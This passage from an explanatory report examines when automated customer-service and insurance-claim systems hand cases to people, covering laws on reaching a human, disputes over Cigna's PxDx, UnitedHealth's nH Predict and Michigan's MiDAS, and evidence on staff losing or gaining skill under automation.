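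A supplier's product documentation may show that the software transfers the transcript and a summary, but not that the employee read or understood them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) makes the general point that neither supplying an explanation nor the recipient's confidence is evidence that the recipient has understood it. The paper includes a "tested handover" among its proposed design patterns, but it examines its proposals only through two hypothetical cases.

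A call centre could cheaply test how well it passes cases to employees. Employees would begin by telling the customer in one sentence what they think the problem is, and the centre would count how often customers correct them. It could also count how often employees ask for something that is already in the record. To find out which format leads to fewer corrections, it could randomly give some employees the full transcript and others a short note.

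Short notes save employees time. If an employee spends ten minutes on a case, at a cost of $6, and two of those minutes go on reading a transcript, the reading costs $1.20. But when the automated agent writes the summary, it can pass on its own misunderstanding. If it mistook a complaint about a late kettle for one about a broken kettle, the summary will describe a broken kettle. The note should therefore include the customer's original message.

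### Legal rights to reach a person

Klarna chose to promise its customers access to a person, but the law now requires some companies to provide it. The European Union's Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as a loan taken out online, and its rules have applied since June 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer has a right to request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract. After that, the right applies only in justified cases, so a customer disputing a charge on an existing loan has less protection than one still choosing a loan.

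Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, is broader. It applies to large companies in general and to suppliers of basic services such as energy and water, and gives them until late December 2026 to adapt. They may not rely on automated answering alone. Customers can ask for a person, and companies have to answer 95% of these requests in less than three minutes on average.

In the United States, similar rights are still proposals. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would make businesses tell callers when AI is answering and transfer them on request to a person in the United States. The bill is also meant to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced plans for a rule that would let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing a single button.

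A right to reach a person may be worth little without a time limit, since a company can comply by putting callers in an hour-long queue. Spain's standard deals with this, but it is expensive to meet because the company needs enough staff for busy periods, and some of them will be idle at other times.

The main objection to these rights is that they send customers to staff even when staff would do no better. At the invented company, an answer with a 5% risk of error costs $2 on average if the software gives it and $8 if an employee does. If 150 customers a week insist on a person for cases like this, the company spends $900 more a week and prevents no errors. It may raise prices to cover this. If it doesn't hire more staff, these customers will also make people with more serious problems wait longer.

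This calculation leaves out customers who would otherwise have given up. If 30 of the 150 would have abandoned a $40 refund because they couldn't get past the software, the right saves them $1,200 together, which is more than it costs the company. Whether the right is worthwhile therefore depends on who uses it, and Gartner's 87% figure isn't enough to determine that. Regulators could find out by requiring companies to report how many customers ask for a person and how often the employee reaches a different result from the software.

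Even a prompt conversation may change nothing if the employee can only read out the software's decision. Some rules on denying insurance claims therefore specify who must make the decision, as well as who must be available to discuss it.

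## Deciding which insurance and benefit claims need a person

Wrongly refusing a claim can do far more harm than wrongly paying one, so many insurers let software approve a claim on its own but allow only a person to refuse one.

### How software processes a claim

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house for 20 hours, and the owner claims $250 for spoiled food. A typical system takes the claim through five steps.

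| Step | What the software does | What sends the claim to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the form and receipts and extracts the date, amount and policy number | An unreadable receipt or missing date |
| Coverage check | Compares the loss with the policy | Policy wording that doesn't clearly settle the claim |
| Fraud score | Estimates the risk of dishonesty, for example from reused receipts | A score above a set limit |
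| Amount limit | Compares the claim with the most the software may pay | A larger claim |
| Decision | Pays or refers the claim | Any remaining doubt and, in many systems, any refusal |

If the claim passes every check and the software pays it, the insurer has achieved straight-through processing.

A high fraud score is a reason to check a claim but is rarely enough to refuse it. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the score flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged claims would be honest.

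### Why software may pay but not refuse

If software can pay up to $500, the most it can wrongly pay on one claim is $500. A wrong refusal can harm the claimant much more than the amount of the claim suggests, for example if a patient goes without treatment or a family can't pay the rent.

Suppose a claims employee costs $20 per claim and makes the wrong decision 2% of the time. Under the cost rule, software that is about to pay $250 should refer the claim if its risk of error is above 10% (20/250 + 2%). If it is about to refuse a claim, and a wrong refusal would do $5,000 worth of harm, it should refer the claim if that risk is above 2.4% (20/5,000 + 2%).

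An insurer that counts only its own costs will reach the opposite conclusion, because a wrong refusal saves it money unless the claimant objects. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 claims of $250, one claimant appeals and wins, and the appeal costs $300 to handle. The insurer still saves $24,450. Because it doesn't count the harm to claimants, laws, contracts or the fear of losing customers have to give it a reason to avoid wrong refusals.

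Automatic payment has risks too. The $500 limit applies to each claim, so people who learn about it may file several false claims for $490. Benefit agencies also tend to recover overpayments from claimants who may already have spent the money, so a wrong payment can harm the person who received it.

### Small claims at Allianz and Lemonade

The German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to A$500 for spoiled food. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven automated agents that divide up the work. They plan the steps, protect the data, check coverage, look for a matching storm in weather records, screen for fraud, calculate the payment and write a summary. This takes less than five minutes. An employee then reads the summary and decides whether to pay.

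Nemo is therefore not an example of straight-through processing, even when it recommends payment. Allianz reports an 80% reduction in processing time, from several days to a day or less. Since the software needs only minutes, most of the remaining time is probably spent waiting for a person. Possible refusals go to experienced claims handlers, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Neither article reports how often employees overturn Nemo's recommendations, which would help show whether the final check is worth the wait.

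Allianz goes further with pet insurance in Germany, where software fully processed 49.7% of claims in 2025. The software sends claims to staff when it is uncertain, but some of the remaining 50.3% may instead have been too large or too complicated for it to attempt.

The American insurer Lemonade automates a similar share. According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, a bot called AI Jim took 96% of customers' first reports of a loss at the end of 2025, and the company automated roughly 55% of claims from start to finish. AI Jim passes a claim to staff if it is not authorised to settle it or detects a cause for concern. It chooses the employee based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

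Lemonade's position on refusals has been less clear. In 2021 it said that it never let AI decline claims automatically, but a year earlier, in the papers for its stock-market launch, it had described AI Jim as paying or declining about a third of claims without human intervention. A spokeswoman told CNN that AI Jim declined claims using preset rules, not AI (republished by KTVZ as *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*). Such rules can check, for example, whether a customer has an active policy, or whether the loss is smaller than the deductible, the part the customer has to bear.

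Whether a rule settles the question matters more to the claimant than whether it counts as AI. An insurer can safely automate a refusal when the policy ended before the loss, provided its records are right and the customer can correct them. A rule is much less suitable when the answer depends on facts it does not cover.

### Cigna's PxDx

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to apply a simple rule to the question of whether care was medically necessary. The system compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. It paid the claim if the codes matched; otherwise, a Cigna medical director, who is a doctor, had to sign the refusal.

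ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum and reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files.

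The low cost of these refusals made smaller claims worth refusing. Former executives said that a conventional refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If a conventional review cost $200, reviewing all those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals were expected to save.

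Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and is used only after treatment. Doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused service. Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match.

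Cigna's 94% figure is compatible with the 300,000 refusals, which would be 6% of the claims if PxDx checked about 5 million in those two months. The figure does not show how many of the refusals were correct. But Cigna's point about timing suggests less harm, since a patient who has already had a test may face a bill but does not go without care.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Cigna argued that its process satisfied plans that require a medical director to decide whether care is necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in March 2025, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The court held that an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's decision just because the director "pushes the button". The court had to assume at this stage that most of the patients' allegations were true,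 so it did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way.

The court did make a finding about three of the six patients. Cigna provided evidence that PxDx had not processed their claims, and the patients offered no evidence that it had. The court also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. It let some of them proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

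In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027, so a verdict on what the doctors did is probably at least a year away.

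### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over nH Predict has more serious consequences, because a refusal can end coverage of a patient's stay in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a facility and what help they will need afterwards. Patients and their families allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to refuse care.

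UnitedHealth Group (2026) denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. According to the company, naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. The doctor reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria and does not rely on nH Predict.

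UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates for a patient's stay, though they make the final choice. Software could therefore affect refusals without recommending any. Suppose two patients each need 20 days of care, but the software predicts 14 days for one and 20 for the other. If the coordinator schedules reviews to match, the first patient faces a possible refusal six days earlier, even though a doctor still makes the decision.

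In 2025 the court dismissed most of the patients' legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. Even if the patients win, the result may show only who made those decisions, not whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) issued an *Order* requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, its expected savings, and the pay and performance evaluations of the coordinators and doctors, but not the source code. The court cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is consistent with the allegations,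 but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, and a higher refusal rate doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota put off deciding whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In a *Scheduling Order* on 1 September, it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Michigan's MiDAS

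The state of Michigan itself established that its software for unemployment claims had made mistakes. The Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, partly to detect fraudulent claims. The system compared claimants' statements with employers' records. When they differed, it could send the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived in time, it could issue a finding of fraud without an employee looking at the case. Many people had stopped claiming by then and never saw the questions. The agency demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it took money from wages and tax refunds.

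The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed those it had made.

| How the agency made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages amount to about 44,000 wrong findings. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, although more than two in five accusations were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much the staff helped.

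After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. MiDAS also treated claimants' failure to reply as evidence that they had lied. It should have sent these cases to a person, because a missing reply doesn't show whether a claimant lied.

### Why appeals do not measure errors

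The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the nH Predict tool has an error rate of about 90%, because more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth replies that the tool does not make refusals. Even if the reversal figure is right, it can't support a 90% error rate overall, because very few patients appeal.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 10 people appeal, and 9 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%. If every appeal reached the right result, 9 of those 10 refusals were wrong. The 990 refusals that nobody appealed could all have been right or all wrong, so from the appeals alone, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9 (0.9%) to 999 (99.9%).

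People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases, more money at stake or a doctor willing to help, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But the sickest patients may have good cases and be too ill to appeal.

Appeals are rare. Rogin, in a report for PBS News Hour, cites federal data showing that health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them, or roughly 98,000. For PxDx, ProPublica found an internal document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal. Many of the patients who didn't appeal may have disagreed with the decision but found it easier to pay a bill of a few hundred dollars.

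A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. The claimant may have supplied a missing document, or the insurer may have decided that a small claim was not worth fighting over. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the refusal was right, either. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Anyone who counted only Cigna's internal appeals would have recorded this refusal as correct.

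To estimate its error rate, an insurer needs to audit a random sample of decisions, including refusals nobody appealed, even though it has to pay independent doctors to review them.

### Who may refuse a claim

Several US states now restrict the use of software to refuse health care. California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, a rule the court quoted in the Cigna case. Senate Bill 1120 added a requirement that an insurer's software use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just data about a group.

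| State law | In force from | Restriction on refusing care as medically unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care; a licensed clinician must decide |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the decision, wholly or partly |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI-based algorithm may not be the sole basis for the decision |
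| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |

The differences in wording could matter in court. An insurer in Nebraska might satisfy the law by showing that a doctor considered something besides the software's recommendation. In Texas, a patient could argue that the recommendation was itself part of the decision. Arizona's law is the most direct about the doctor's work. It requires a doctor to review each refusal individually, which a doctor who signs a batch of 50 has not done.

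These state laws leave large gaps. Many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely protects such plans from state insurance rules. State laws also have little effect on Medicare Advantage. Federal rules for that program require a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a refusal on medical grounds, and insurers must consider the individual patient, not just an algorithm's prediction.

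German law applies the distinction between paying and refusing more broadly. European data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by software. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act makes an exception for insurance decisions that grant the customer's request. An insurer such as Allianz can pay a pet claim automatically under this exception, but needs another legal basis to refuse one automatically.

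Medicare itself has begun to use more software. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run for six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision not to approve. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, or provide the treatment first and have the claim reviewed before payment.

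WISeR pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, adjusted for the quality of its work. Like a supplier paid per resolution, the company may profit from a decision that harms the person whose case it handles. Medicare can reduce this danger by auditing decisions and penalising companies for bad ones. But if it relies on appeals and resubmissions to find bad decisions, it will miss those where the doctor gave up after the first refusal.

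### Whether a signature means a review

Requiring a signature makes someone responsible for a refusal, but it doesn't ensure that this person reads the file. Having doctors read files is expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 refusals, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for two months. An employer that requires a signature but hires too few doctors to read the files has in effect decided that most refusals won't be reviewed.

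Pressure to work quickly can weaken even a review meant to be thorough. Debby Day, then a medical director at Cigna, told ProPublica that her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Her work included decisions about life-saving drugs and complex surgery. She also said that the nurses who prepared the cases had become careless, according to an extract on the blog Angry Bear. This is one employee's account, but a doctor who depends on a nurse's summary will miss whatever the nurse left out.

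Regulators could require insurers to report the time spent on each refusal, whether the doctor opened the patient's file, and how often doctors overturned the software. None of these measures is conclusive, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it, and an overturn rate near zero could mean either that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

Test cases can distinguish between these explanations. The insurer would take old claims that independent doctors agree it should have paid, mark them as recommended refusals, and mix them into its own doctors' ordinary work. If its doctors sign 90 out of 100 of these refusals, their review catches only 10% of such mistakes. No patient is at risk, because the insurer has already settled the claims. The doctors would know that some cases are tests but not which ones, so they would have a reason to read every file.

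## Keeping staff capable when only hard cases reach them

Escalating a case makes sense only if the employee who receives it will probably handle it better than the software. Automation can make this less likely over time, because it takes away the ordinary cases staff used to learn from and leaves them with almost only difficult ones.

### Why work falls more slowly than calls

ICMI's *AI Took the Easy Calls. Now Your Best Agents Are Leaving*, an article from the call-centre trade press, describes a centre that receives 100,000 calls a month, averaging six minutes each, until software handles 60% of them. The effect on staff depends on which calls the software takes. For example, if it takes 60,000 easy calls lasting four minutes each, staff are left with 40,000 hard calls lasting nine minutes each.

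| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered by staff each month | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Average length | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Hours of work | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Staff needed, at 100 hours of calls each | 100 | 60 |
| Hard calls in six hours on the phone | 24 | 40 |

Calls fall by 60%, but work falls by only 40%. If the centre cut its staff in line with calls, 40 people would have the work of 60. The average call would also last 50% longer even though nobody had slowed down, so a manager who kept the old six-minute target would think the whole team was underperforming. If each remaining customer also spent an extra minute explaining what had gone wrong with the software, the reduction in work would shrink from 40% to about 33%.

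Each hour of work also becomes more demanding. An employee who spends six hours a day on the phone used to take 24 hard calls and 36 easy ones, and now takes 40 hard calls. ICMI argues that the easy calls gave staff a rest between hard ones, and that centres should now leave more free time in the day.

### Evidence of strain

The Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers between September and November 2025. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that they dealt with an average of 8.55 customer complaints a day before AI was introduced and 10.08 afterwards, an increase of 18%. About 61% said their working conditions had got worse, and 63% had received complaints caused by AI systems.

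These figures are weak evidence of AI's effects. The sample is small and mixes centres that had introduced AI with centres that had not, so the before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. Complaints might have risen anyway. A union also has an interest in the result. Only 1.5% of the workers reported any consultation about the new systems, so some of their dissatisfaction may be about how managers introduced AI.

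The survey also doesn't separate two causes of strain that need different solutions. Staff may get more complaints because the software is bad, or because software that works well leaves them only the difficult customers. The first cause was probably important in Korea. In a separate survey of 706 people who had used call-centre AI there, 54% were dissatisfied and 18% satisfied. Better software would reduce complaints about the software itself, but it would also take over more of the easy calls.

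The American evidence is no stronger. Customer Experience Dive cites Gartner research in which 60% of employees did not want to take on more complex tasks. ICMI puts annual staff turnover in call centres at 30% to 45% and says that people are now leaving faster, but gives no figures for the increase. A day of 40 hard calls is probably more tiring than the old mix of easy and hard ones, but these sources contain no measurements of the difference.

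### Three effects on skill

Fallback skill is a worker's ability to do the task unaided when the software fails or cannot finish it. The classic account of how automation affects this skill is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considered industrial plant operators who watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Operators usually take over because the process is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than people who run the plant by hand.

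Bainbridge argued that training courses can't easily replace that practice, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have the same skills.

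Call-centre staff are in a different position from an operator who waits days for an alarm, because they still talk to customers all day. Automation could affect their skill in three ways:

- Experienced staff lose practice at the work the software has taken over. Someone who hasn't processed an ordinary refund for a year may have forgotten the steps when the software breaks down, or may miss a mistake when checking its work.
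- Newcomers lose the easy cases on which they would have learned. An employee whose first refund request is the kettle bought 34 days ago has to judge an exception without having seen the 30-day rule applied to ordinary purchases.
- Hard cases may themselves teach. An employee who takes 40 hard calls a day instead of 24 gets more practice at judging exceptions and calming angry customers.

Bainbridge recognised a version of the last effect. Operators who often deal with alarms gain a lot of experience in their normal work, so the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

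Some lost skills don't matter. If the software always calculates postage correctly, staff can safely forget the rates. A company needs to protect the skills staff use to handle hard cases, check the software and keep working when it breaks down.

### A model of learning and forgetting

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a company that shares a task between software and a worker. They measure skill as the share of a standard workload that the worker would complete correctly without help. For a worker who is less skilled than the software, skill in the next period is

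s + φhπ(1 − π)(α − s) − γ(1 − h)(1 − π)(α − s).

Here s is current skill, α is the share the software completes correctly when it works, and π is the probability that it fails. The company chooses h, which runs from 0 if it leaves everything to the software to 1 if it involves the worker fully. φ sets how fast the worker learns, and γ sets how fast the worker forgets. The second term is what the worker learns, and the third is what the worker forgets.

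One of the paper's examples uses φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3, software that completes 50% of the workload correctly when it works, and a 45% chance of failure. A worker whose skill is 30% is 20 points below the software. With full involvement, the worker gains 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 20, or about 2.5 points, and rises to 32.5%. With no involvement, the worker loses 0.3 × 0.55 × 20, or 3.3 points, and falls to 26.7%. Skill stays level if involvement (h) is about 57%.

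The next table changes only the software's chance of failure.

| Chance that the software fails | Gain with full involvement | Loss with no involvement | Involvement that keeps skill level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points | 40% |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 3.0 points | 55% |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5.4 points | 86% |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 5.9 points | 98% |

In the model, workers learn most when the software fails half the time. They learn by seeing it do the job well and by practising when it fails, so they learn less if either is rare. They also forget more as the software becomes more reliable, because it does the work more often. A company that wants to preserve skill therefore has to involve staff more as the software improves, even though it needs them less.

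The peak follows from the assumption that the two kinds of experience multiply each other's effect. Among other assumptions, Singh and colleagues tried one in which workers learn only from the software's successes. Workers would then learn most from software that never failed, and with the same constants, an involvement of 37.5% would keep their skill steady whatever the chance of failure. The equation shows how reliable software could erode skill, but testing whether it does requires data from real workplaces.

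The model also has only one kind of task, on which the software sometimes fails. In a call centre, the software fails mostly on hard cases, so staff may get plenty of practice at those and none at easy ones. A single measure of skill can't represent their ability at both.

### Why a company may let skill decline

In the model, working software does the task better than the worker, so the company involves the worker only to have someone useful available when the software fails. With the wages and revenue in the paper's example, the most profitable skill level for the next period is about 25%. The company would therefore leave the worker with 30% skill uninvolved and let their skill fall to 26.7%, which is still above that level. If it expected the software to become more reliable, it would aim for an even lower skill level.

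This target includes only the company's revenue and wages. It leaves out the money customers lose when a less skilled employee gets their case wrong, just as an insurer that counts only its own costs ignores the harm of a wrongful refusal.

The cost rule for escalation can worsen the decline in staff skill. At the invented company where staff time costs $6 per case and an error costs $40, the threshold is 20% when staff err 5% of the time. If lack of practice raises their error rate to 10%, the threshold rises to 25% (6/40 + 10%). The software then keeps more cases, so staff get even less practice. The rule finds the cheapest decision for each case, but it doesn't account for how today's decisions affect staff skill in the next year.

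Whether staff can leave may affect which workers a company involves and how much it invests in their skills. In the model, two employers pay the same wages, so workers choose the job that builds more valuable skills. This gives the company a reason to involve its more skilled workers, who gain most from becoming more skilled, whereas a company whose workers can't leave concentrates on the least skilled. But if workers give little weight to skills when they choose a job, the risk of losing them makes the company invest less.

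It is unclear which of these applies to call centres. If Gartner's 60% figure is reliable, many staff may prefer an easier job to one that teaches them more. High turnover also makes investing in skills less attractive. If 40% of staff leave each year, only 36% of those who complete a course will still be there two years later.

### Evidence that people lose skills

The most detailed case comes from accounting. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm in northern Europe whose software calculated how the value of clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery fell each year, then prepared the tax reports. The accountants remained legally responsible for the results, but they found the software so dependable that they stopped checking its reports and rarely opened the function that explained its calculations.

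After seven years, managers replaced the software to simplify the firm's computer systems. The new system could not do these calculations, so the accountants had to do them in spreadsheets and discovered that they no longer knew how. They regained the skill through slow practice on real accounts. One described the manual checks as painstaking but said they made the whole process clearer.

The firm had tried to prevent this by appointing one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, but a colleague recalled tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already handled everything they covered. The appointed accountant disliked the decision to remove the software and left soon afterwards. A company that relies on one expert for its fallback skills can lose them if that person resigns.

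The case shows some staff losing skills and others never fully learning them. One accountant had handled these assets for years before the software arrived. Two others joined around the time the firm introduced it and never mastered the finer points. The two problems could look identical in a company's results, but people who have lost skills need a refresher, while those who never learned them need proper training.

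Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly after the software had gone, and only a few of them described losing these skills. Nobody had tested the accountants beforehand, so the study can't show how much they lost. The software also did nearly the whole task, including the complicated parts, so call-centre staff who still receive the complicated cases should lose less.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Before the doctors began using AI routinely, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 22.4%.

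Critics have raised serious objections to the conclusion that the doctors had lost skill. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor is likely to find. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. It covered only 19 doctors, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The result justifies running a better study, but not assuming that any other profession would lose a fifth of its ability.

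Research by Margondai and colleagues suggests that automation leaves pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Call-centre work consists mostly of this kind of thinking. An employee who is out of practice may still type and speak as fluently as ever but miss the reason a refund failed, so a manager who listens only for confidence won't notice the decline.

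The closest evidence on newcomers comes from studies of learners. Singh and colleagues cite one in which school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but once they lost access, they scored below classmates who had never used it. In another study, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library were worse at reading and correcting code by themselves. A new call-centre employee who never sees the easy cases could be worse off than these learners, who at least saw the exercises the software did for them.

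Earlier tools did not always have this effect. Margondai and colleagues point to reviews of dozens of classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A tool that takes over one step can leave people more time to practise the rest. The hopeful view of a call centre that receives only hard cases is that its staff will benefit in the same way.

### Evidence that staff learn from AI

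The best evidence from customer support suggests that automated assistance helps staff learn. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support staff as their company gradually gave them an assistant that suggested replies. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled staff became faster and better, while the most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

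The researchers also found that when the assistant broke down, staff who had been using it were still more productive than before they received it. If they had only been copying its suggestions, their productivity should have fallen back to the old level, so they appear to have learned something they could use without it.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI always makes support staff dependent. But people still handled every conversation, including the easy ones, with suggestions from the assistant. This gave them both the practice and the good examples that learning requires in Singh and colleagues' model. An automated agent that finishes easy cases alone provides neither, so staff who learned from an assistant might forget those lessons after the company automates those conversations.

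In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the weakest staff gained most. Alibaba randomly gave some of its 5,940 after-sales workers an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Among the fifth of staff with the lowest previous ratings, the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.81 points out of 5. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. Some of the top fifth had probably been lucky earlier, and their ratings would have fallen anyway, but comparing them with top-rated staff who had no assistant should largely account for that.

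Ni and colleagues think the assistant caused this decline by disrupting how the best workers managed several chats at once, rather than by eroding their skill. When these workers used it, they spent roughly a quarter more time away from each customer, although the evidence for that increase is weak. They also took about 9% longer to reply. The delays appeared in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant had finished its part. Overreliance is an unlikely explanation, because top performers used the assistant least, in about 18% of their chats compared with 39% for the weakest staff. A company that sees quality fall after introducing AI should check how the tool has changed the working day before retraining staff.

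There is almost no direct evidence of skill loss in call centres. None of these studies tested call-centre staff on the kinds of case that software had taken away from them. Ni and colleagues leave long-run learning and loss of skill to future research. Alibaba's trial of an automated agent lasted only 17 days, too short to detect either. The staff also took over most of the automated chats and continued to handle all the others, so they had little opportunity to lose skills.

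A large centre could fill this gap itself. It would randomly assign half of its staff to keep receiving some ordinary cases and the other half to receive only cases the software could not handle. After six months, both groups would work through the same set of closed cases without software. With 30 people in each group and 50 cases per person, a rise in errors from 5% to 10% would probably be detectable. The test would take each employee about a day. It should include both ordinary and hard cases, because a group that had become worse at ordinary cases might have become better at hard ones.

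### Remedies and their costs

Suppose that at the call centre with 40,000 hard calls a month, an hour of staff time costs $36 and an error costs $40. If lost skill raises the staff's error rate on these calls by one percentage point, the centre makes 400 more errors a month, which cost $16,000. The table shows how large an increase in the error rate each remedy would have to prevent to pay for itself.

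| Remedy | Staff time each month | Cost each month | Increase in errors it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls for newcomers only | 160 hours | $5,760 | 0.4 points |
| One ordinary call after every fourth hard call, for everyone | 667 hours | $24,000 | 1.5 points |
| Two hours of unaided practice per person | 120 hours | $4,320 | 0.3 points |
| Individual training with AI data | 180 hours | $6,480 plus software | at least 0.4 points |

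The centre could give newcomers easy calls to practise on. With 60 staff and a yearly turnover of 40%, it hires about two people a month. If each spent the first four weeks taking 30 easy calls a day, at perhaps eight minutes a call, the two of them would need only 1,200 of the 60,000 easy calls. This would restore the practice that newcomers lose, and customers would get someone solving a simple problem rather than struggling with an exception. No study in a call centre has tested the idea, but it needs so few calls that it is a sensible place to start.

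Giving everyone some ordinary calls takes much more staff time, because experienced staff answer calls that the software could have handled. It would reduce the centre's saving in work from 40% to 33%. It would also give staff an easier call after several hard ones. Customer Experience Dive reports that some companies are exploring this idea, but Tim McDougal, who leads Deloitte's contact-centre practice, told the publication that such routing may be hard to scale.

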